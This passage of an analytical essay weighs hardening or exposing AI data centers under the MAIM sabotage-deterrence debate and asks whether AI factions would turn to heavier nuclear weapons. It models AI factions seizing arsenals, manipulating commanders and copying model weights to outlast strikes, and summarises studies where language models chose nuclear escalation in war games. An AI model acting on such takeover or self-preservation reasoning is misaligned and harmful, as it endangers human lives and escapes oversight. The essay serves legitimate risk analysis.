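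Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify their data centers. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. A country with a good missile shield might think it could attack first and shoot down whatever missiles the other side had left. The other side would then build more missiles to get through the shield. Leaving their cities open to retaliation gave both countries less reason to strike first or to build more weapons.

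The parallel is weaker than it looks, because the treaty let each country harden its silos and defend one field of missiles with interceptors. Cities stayed exposed, but the weapons that would be used to retaliate for an attack on them could be protected. Whether the treaty supports leaving data centers exposed therefore depends on whether they are more like cities or silos.

### The case for protecting them

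Nuclear strategists generally want both sides to have a secure second strike, meaning enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate, so that neither side has to hurry to strike in a crisis. Vulnerable weapons, such as the ten-warhead missiles, tempt both sides to strike early.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat of one permanent. He recommends that the United States hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure, and that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that no single advance would justify a war.

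Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also take the Cold War as their model in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy would make the AI industry resilient enough to keep progressing through attacks, and would prepare defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. It does not depend on winning or slowing the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most tasks.

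Governments also have more ordinary reasons to protect compute. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority because federal agencies increasingly depend on AI. Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that rivals in an AI arms race have an incentive to degrade each other's resources, and cites Iran's drone attacks as an example.

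### Retaliatory force or bid for dominance

A missile in a silo stays about as dangerous from year to year, so a rival can tolerate it for decades. A protected training project, however, might produce a far more capable system within the year. If the rival believes that such a system would give its owner permanent control, it has a reason to act early, because its own position worsens with every month the project is protected.

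Other data centers are more like missile silos. If a data center that handles military logistics or keeps banks running would survive an attack, an enemy has less to gain from attacking it by surprise. But the same chips can do either job, and an owner can switch them between jobs without changing anything visible from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its project while refusing demands for transparency and ignoring milder sabotage, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. This is partly reasonable, since a peaceful owner could at least let inspectors in. But MAIM's threats of sabotage would give even a cautious owner a reason to harden, and the redesign reported in the UAE followed attacks by a neighbor, not a decision to seek dominance, so a rival that treated hardening as proof of hostility would sometimes be wrong.

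A protected project is also more alarming if AI could undo nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, James Fearon doubts that AGI would allow a country to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. The attacker could never test its plan, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off outside networks. If Fearon is right, a government can tolerate a rival's buried data center, because its own missiles will still deter an attack. In the same collection, however, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming attack could lead to a preventive war even if the attack was never possible.

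Building a bunker risks provoking an attack, because a rival that cannot accept the finished bunker has its best chance to strike while the site is still open. One defender of MAIM, commenting on a critical article, suggests that states could threaten any project that starts building a large underground data center. Iran is mixed evidence on whether they would carry out the threat, since the United States and Israel bombed other nuclear sites there but not Pickaxe Mountain.

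### Doubts about the threat

Leaving data centers exposed makes sense only if the threat to sabotage them works. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that it would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined rival by making it spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. On that view, some hardening is a sign that MAIM is working, although hardening would eventually make the threat impossible to carry out.

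Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If so, an exposed data center deep inside a large country may already be safe from most conventional attacks, and hardening it would add less protection than it would in the Gulf. In the 2026 model of strikes on compute, destroying data centers alone caused very little delay, which also suggests that hardening them has limited value.

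A government also has to know when to act. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that a missile launch is unmistakable, while a country can advance AI in steps too small to justify an attack. It adds that underground sites or distributed computing could hide a project altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that MAIM assumes governments can detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time. Abecassis thinks the step from automated research to superintelligence could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Burial makes the problem worse under either estimate, because the heat from a large underground site reveals that it is running but not what the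 chips are computing.

Critics also worry about escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more dangerous. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that China's long-range missiles seem unable to carry out a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear, so American commanders might have to guess whether approaching missiles were nuclear.

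Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an uncontrolled race would bring these dangers anyway, and that MAIM at least adds warnings and agreed steps. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, however, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high if states hold back AI by threatening sabotage. They say this arrangement stays stable only if projects remain both visible and easy to sabotage.

### Less likely and worse

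Delaney lists the ways China might attack American AI projects, from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks, covert sabotage, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that damage electronics across the continent. He expects each to be much less likely than the one before. Hardening a site so that only a nuclear weapon can stop it therefore makes an attack less likely, but an attack would kill more people.

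The last method on Delaney's list, an explosion above the atmosphere, departs from the pattern of larger weapons and lower bursts. It produces no local fallout and could cut the power to a bunker that no surface burst could crush. Delaney thinks it could set AI back by years. It could also kill many people indirectly by shutting down hospitals, water supplies and food distribution.

Whether burial saves lives depends on how much less likely an attack becomes. It raises expected deaths if

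P(nuclear) × D(nuclear) > P(conventional) × D(conventional)

where P(nuclear) is the chance of a nuclear attack on the buried site, P(conventional) is the chance of a conventional attack if the site stays exposed, and each D is the average number of deaths that such an attack would cause, including deaths in any war that follows.

The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose an exposed site has a 20 percent chance of a conventional strike over ten years, and the strike kills 200 people. If the owner buries the site, only a nuclear weapon can stop it, and using one kills 300,000 people, which is within the range the National Research Council calculated for a 300 kt penetrator on a remote bunker. Suppose also that, between nuclear powers, half of all nuclear strikes on a data center would lead to a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. The last column gives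 the chance of a nuclear attack above which burial raises expected deaths.

| Situation | Deaths per conventional attack | Deaths per nuclear attack | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a wider war | 200 | 300,000 | 0.013 percent |
| 2 percent of conventional attacks lead to nuclear war | 2 million | 50.3 million | 0.8 percent |
| 10 percent of conventional attacks lead to nuclear war | 10 million | 50.3 million | 4 percent |

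The first row might describe a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. Burial helps its people only if it cuts the chance of attack by a factor of at least 1,500, from 20 percent to about 1 in 7,500. The case for burial is stronger between nuclear powers, because even a conventional strike could lead to catastrophe. In the third row, burial saves lives on average if it cuts the chance of attack from 20 percent to less than 4 percent.

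If a heavier weapon killed 600,000 people instead of 300,000, the break-even chance in the first row would fall by half, but the other two would hardly change. Between nuclear powers, most of the expected deaths come from the war that might follow, and fallout from the bunker itself accounts for less than 1 percent. The pressure toward larger weapons therefore matters most for civilians where a nuclear attack would probably not lead to a wider war.

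Burial looks worse if it protects a site only partly or invites an attack during construction. An attacker can usually still reach a large site's cooling equipment with conventional weapons. If burial only halves the chance of a conventional attack, the break-even in the second row drops from 0.8 to 0.4 percent. If burial rules out conventional attacks on the finished site but the digging adds a 5 percent chance of one during construction, the break-even is 0.6 percent. Burial would look better if exposure tempted a rival enough to raise the chance of attack to 40 percent, which would double the break-even from 0.8 to 1.6 percent.

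The calculation omits the danger from AI itself, which is the main concern behind MAIM. If keeping projects vulnerable lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, 200 times the expected deaths from the exposed site in the second row. Anyone who accepts that premise will favor exposure almost regardless of fallout. But the benefit exists only if the threat of sabotage restrains dangerous projects. Delaney puts the chance that the threat slows AI by at least six months at about 25 percent. He multiplies his estimates of the chances that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it (70 percent), that China would then attack (60 percent) and that the United States would back down (60 percent).

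### Ways around the dilemma

A hardened data center is less alarming if outsiders know what is happening inside. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centers and technology that verifies where chips are. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that this is harder than inspecting nuclear plants because civilian and military AI often work in the same way on the same equipment, so an inspector would need extensive access to a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognizably different, for example by using distinct hardware. That could show which sites serve the armed forces, but it would not reveal whether the owner of a commercial site had secretly begun training dangerous AI.

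States could also agree on how much protection is acceptable. A ban on all fortification would leave data centers open to cheap drones, which no government is likely to accept after the attacks in the Gulf. Judging from the weapon calculations, a better limit would allow roofs and vaults that withstand a few hundred psi but ban deep tunnels for large sites. This protection would stop drones without requiring an attacker with accurate nuclear weapons to detonate them near the ground. Owners would give up little, since a gigawatt site has to keep its cooling equipment exposed anyway. Rivals could use satellites to watch for tunneling, which would take years, but small bunkers would be much harder to police.

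Delaney suggests that those who favor MAIM put data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate.

None of these agreements would keep a site vulnerable if its owner threatened nuclear war over any attack on it. The MAIM defender who suggested threatening underground construction calls this "effective hardening," because it protects a building without physical reinforcement. Wildeford and Delaney describe a promise of massive retaliation as a risky way for the United States to reject MAIM. An agreement on vulnerability would therefore need to limit retaliation, for example by allowing a state to answer an attack on a data center only by attacking a data center. In the made-up example, reducing the risk of escalation from 10 to 2 percent cuts the expected deaths from an exposed site by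 four-fifths. The limit would also make attacks more tempting, but they would have to become five times as likely to cancel that gain. Credibility is a harder problem, because other states may not believe during a crisis that a nuclear power would keep to the limit.

Barnett and Scher propose removing the reason to attack data centers. They want governments to build the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, under international monitoring, and then to use them. They rate this as the scenario with a low risk of war, but consider it difficult to carry out. If it worked, the owner of an ordinary data center could bury it without alarming anyone, provided that inspectors still had access.

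## Whether AI factions would turn to the heavier weapons

The debate over hardening data centers or leaving them exposed assumes that governments choose the weapons. If an AI faction chose them, it would turn to higher yields, lower bursts or more warheads only under four conditions:

1. It can obtain nuclear weapons and deliver them.
2. Destroying a rival's compute gains it enough to justify an attack.
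3. Cheaper ways of stopping the rival's machines fail.
4. Harm to people does not restrain it.

### Getting a weapon, and getting a heavy one

A faction could take over a state's arsenal, persuade the people in charge of one to use it, or build its own weapons. A takeover would have to get past isolated networks, physical locks and crews who must act together. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). (Israel and North Korea are missing from their list.)

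Persuading commanders looks easier for an AI faction than controlling the weapons directly. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but adds that AI already advises human strategists. The US military used Anthropic's Claude model during its January raid on Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios. An adviser can affect which options commanders see and how urgent a threat seems. But the faction would then depend on people whose own cities could be destroyed in a nuclear war.

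Even a faction that controlled an arsenal could use only the weapons in it, and no warhead known to be in service has the 15 to 25 Mt yield needed for a surface burst to reach a tunnel 300 meters down.

To get heavier weapons, a faction would have to build them. It might need fewer tests than the Cold War powers did, since it would have plenty of computing power for simulations. It would still need uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large, hard to hide and slow to build, so rivals would have years to notice.

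Detonating an existing warhead at a lower height is much easier than building a larger one. A faction with a captured arsenal would therefore be more likely to use surface bursts and extra warheads than higher yields. The surface bursts would still expose people downwind to dangerous fallout.

### When the target can be copied

A large model's weights take up about two terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection can copy them in 27 minutes, slightly less than the flight time of an intercontinental missile. An owner that detected a launch could send the model to another site before the warhead arrived, though a careful owner would have stored copies elsewhere long before the launch.

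If an attacker has the same independent chance, p, of finding and destroying each of n copies, its chance of destroying them all is p^n, which falls with each added copy.

| Copies | Chance of destroying all, at 90 percent each | Chance of destroying all, at 99 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 99 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent | 90 percent |
| 100 | about 1 in 38,000 | 37 percent |

The chances of finding each copy would not really be independent. An attacker that stole a list of the hiding places might find every copy at once, while one that overlooked a class of hiding places would miss many copies. In both cases, the outcome depends on finding the copies and almost not at all on the yield of the weapons.

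A copy of the model on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, so an attacker might target the chips instead. This could greatly reduce how many copies a rival runs at once and how fast it trains a successor, but it could hardly stop the model from running altogether. The best AI chips now have nearly 300 gigabytes of memory each, so a single server with eight of them could hold the whole model and would fit in an office basement.

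Some attackers would conclude that an attack is pointless, because bombing one site would destroy some of the rival's chips but leave its model intact and give it a reason to retaliate. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so a half-finished training run is not much more vulnerable. If those copies are stored at another site, the attack erases only the work done since the last copy.

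An attacker that cared about scale might instead try to destroy every large site. It would need more warheads, but it would need low bursts or high yields only against hard or deep sites. If the 2026 model of strikes on compute is right, the attacker would also have to keep bombing or destroy the chip factories to gain much time.

A faction would usually gain more by capturing a rival's data center than by destroying it, because it could load its own model onto the chips. At the price of Stargate UAE, a nuclear strike on a 1 GW site would destroy $30 billion of equipment that the attacker could have used. The strike makes sense only if the attacker can't capture the site and fears what the rival will do with it more than it wants the chips.

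An AI faction with hidden backups can survive an attack, so it has less reason to panic and strike first. But threats to its data centers may deter it less than threats to a city deter a government.

### Whether capable machines would favor precision

A faction able to fight over data centers would probably be good at guidance, robotics and hacking, all of which can replace explosive power. One doubt about attacking silos with conventional cruise missiles was whether the missiles would stay accurate without satellite navigation. Better image recognition could help by letting them navigate by the ground beneath them.

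Robots would make functional defeat last longer. An attacker could keep drones near a buried site and hit each cooling unit as the owner replaced it, or send small machines through tunnels and ducts. Software that finds flaws quickly could also shorten the long preparation that a cyberattack like Stuxnet requires.

The defender would have the same technology. It could find and fix its own software flaws, shoot down drones and send robots to repair pipes under fire. A bunker without people needs no living quarters or breathable air, and robotic tunneling might make it much cheaper to dig deeper. Better guidance for the attacker's weapons would do little to offset the extra depth.

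Precise weapons can usually shut down a large site by hitting its cooling, so only a small, sealed site of about 2 MW still calls for a heavy nuclear weapon. Such a site would hold 1,440 chips in 20 racks of 72, enough to run 180 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Those copies could plan, write software and direct allies.

But the same copies could run on 180 separate servers in ordinary buildings, so the site that most requires a large weapon is also among the easiest to replace. Destroying it makes sense if it holds something the owner can't copy, such as the only trusted link to the owner's weapons, or if the owner has kept its only backup there.

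### Radiation doses for people and for chips

Fallout deaths might not trouble a faction that did not care about people. It would still care about damage to its own machines, which tolerate more radiation than people do.

Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam for Project Suncatcher, a 2025 study of data centers in orbit. The chip's memory was the most sensitive part and began to behave irregularly at about 20 Gy. Google exposed one chip to 150 Gy, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure. Chips designed to resist radiation withstand far more. BAE Systems rates the RAD750, the processor in NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, at 2,000 to 10,000 Gy. It is far slower than an AI chip, so a faction could use such parts to control pumps and robots but not to run a large model.

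| Effect | Dose |
|---|---|
| About half of the people exposed die | 4 Gy |
| Memory irregularities begin in Google's AI chip | about 20 Gy |
| Highest dose in Google's test, with no permanent failure | 150 Gy |
| Rating of the RAD750 | 2,000 to 10,000 Gy |

Protons and fallout do not damage chips in exactly the same way, so the comparison is rough. Nuclear weapons also produce an electromagnetic pulse, which is a separate danger to electronics.

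An example shows what the difference means downwind. Suppose fallout arrives one hour after the explosion and the outdoor dose rate is then 10 Gy an hour. Adding up the usual decay rule gives the dose between times t₁ and t₂, in hours after the explosion:

Dose = 5 × R₁ × (t₁^(−0.2) − t₂^(−0.2))

where R₁ is the dose rate at one hour. A person who stays outdoors for the next hour receives about 6.5 Gy and will probably die. A robot left outside indefinitely receives 50 Gy in total, which might cause memory errors but is a third of what Google's chip survived.

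Chips inside a building would receive a much smaller dose. About a meter of packed earth cuts radiation from fallout by a factor of roughly 1,000, so machines under that much cover would receive 0.05 Gy. The same cover would protect people, but most people downwind live in ordinary houses. Anyone in a shelter also has to come out eventually for food and water, whereas a sealed machine site only has to maintain its power and cooling.

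Fallout would still settle on the site's cooling equipment, and technicians could not safely work outside for days or weeks. A site that depended on human repairs might therefore fail even though its chips had received almost no radiation.

### What a faction would lose

Repairs are only one of the things a faction would need people for. Technicians replace parts, utility workers keep the grid running, and thousands of specialists operate the factories that make advanced chips. If a tenth of a faction's remaining chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, half would be gone in about six and a half years. A faction that started a nuclear war could win it and still gradually lose the hardware it runs on.

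An AI faction's dependence on people would protect some of them more than others. The faction would have strong reasons not to contaminate a chip-making region, but much weaker reasons to spare farmers downwind of a rival's bunker. This protection would weaken if robots took over mining, power and chip production, because the faction would then need few people or none.

Human allies could restrain a faction more directly. They may live downwind of a strike, or control the faction's electricity or its access to weapons. But allies do not guarantee restraint. In the Second World War, governments on both sides bombed cities with wide public support, and people who believed they were fighting for survival might accept terrible losses on the other side.

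A nuclear attack would also invite retaliation from the rival and from governments that had stayed out of the fight. Once an AI system had used a nuclear weapon, every government would have a reason to shut down any data center it suspected. Gigawatt sites are easy to find by their heat and impossible to move. The faction might survive as copies on disks, but it would lose its ability to act. The threat of retaliation would do much less to deter a faction that expects to lose everything anyway.

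Bargaining could leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two factions dispute 100 GW of compute, a war would destroy 40 GW, and the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning what remains. The stronger side can expect 36 GW from fighting and the weaker side 24 GW, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger side between 36 and 76 GW.

People fight wars despite this arithmetic, partly because each side bluffs about its strength and partly because neither trusts the other to keep a deal. AI systems might be better at checking one another's claims, for example by opening their code to inspection, but worse at keeping promises. If one faction doubles its power every few months, a division that is fair today will look like a bad deal to it by the end of the year. Its rival, knowing this, would be strongly tempted to strike early.

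Some of the conditions for using heavier weapons also make others less likely. A faction that relies on a government for its weapons has human allies who can restrain it. One that no longer needs people must have robots that can mine, build and repair, and those robots would give it ways to attack a bunker that take fewer resources. The most dangerous case may be a faction between these two that controls an arsenal, has little industry of its own and believes it is about to lose.

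### AI systems in simulated nuclear crises

No experiment has put an AI faction in this position, but in several, language models have made decisions in simulated nuclear crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated 14 days of interaction among eight imaginary nations, all controlled by the same model. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The study tested five models, now long out of date, in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

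GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose them in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose them in about 7 percent. Its reason for one attack ended, "We have it! Let's use it." This result is worrying because an AI faction might have lost or discarded such training. But a faction would need a strategy to seize an arsenal, and a model that gives reasons like that is hardly pursuing one.

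The figure that made headlines in 2026 came from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In that study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

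Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear threats or preparations, so the two findings are easy to confuse. Payne scored each option and counted any score of 450 or above as tactical use. A threat of a strategic strike scored 850, so a game in which a player went straight to that threat would apparently count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a weapon.

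All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule meant to simulate accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. A critic on the forum LessWrong counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and objects that they could make an action more severe but never less (*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*).

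The scoring also rewarded escalation. The player who took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. The victory conditions did not include civilian deaths. These rules may help explain why no model chose any of the eight available concessions, although a player who cared only about winning could still have used one to buy time.

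The effect of deadlines seems more relevant to AI factions. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and never won. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won three-quarters of them. A faction that thought a rival was months from an unbeatable lead would face a similar deadline. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

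GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets, and in one explanation it described using low-yield weapons and avoiding population centers. Gemini threatened to attack the enemy's population. Neither model had to choose a yield or burst height for a protected target, so the games do not test whether AI factions would use heavier weapons against such targets.

Other study designs have produced much less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. The models chose nuclear threats far more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. The answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation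 questions.

A low rate of nuclear use per decision is less reassuring than it sounds because the risk can add up over many decisions. Gemini had the highest rate, 1.9 percent. If a faction ran that risk independently in each of 50 crises, it would have about a 62 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon at least once. Real crises would not be independent, however, and the scenarios may be more extreme than most real crises.

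*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, even after Red received more tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't identify the cause. If the change in goals was the cause, the last version is the most relevant to an AI faction, which by definition has its own aims.

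Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned to escalate from their training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie also argue that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war.

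The models in these games were playing human leaders. Payne's players received biographies, including one of a young president worried about looking weak. They had no chips to lose, no copies stored elsewhere and no need for factories after the war. The games give some reason to doubt that AI systems will share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but almost no information about what a faction protecting its own compute would choose.

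### Harm without heavier weapons

Writers on conflict among AI systems have mostly worried about dangers other than larger nuclear weapons. Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes companies that hand their management to AI systems and trade with one another ever faster. No system sets out to hurt anyone, but together they use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. This could happen without a war, and Critch does not discuss nuclear yields.

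RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. It lists the ability to survive without human maintenance among the things an AI system would need to wipe out humanity. Dependence on that maintenance would also restrain a faction. The paper does not cover which weapon one AI system would use on another's data center. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

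Critch's account suggests how an AI faction indifferent to people could kill them without bombing anything. If the faction controlled much of the economy, it could outbid a rival for chips and electricity, and people who needed the same electricity would also go without.
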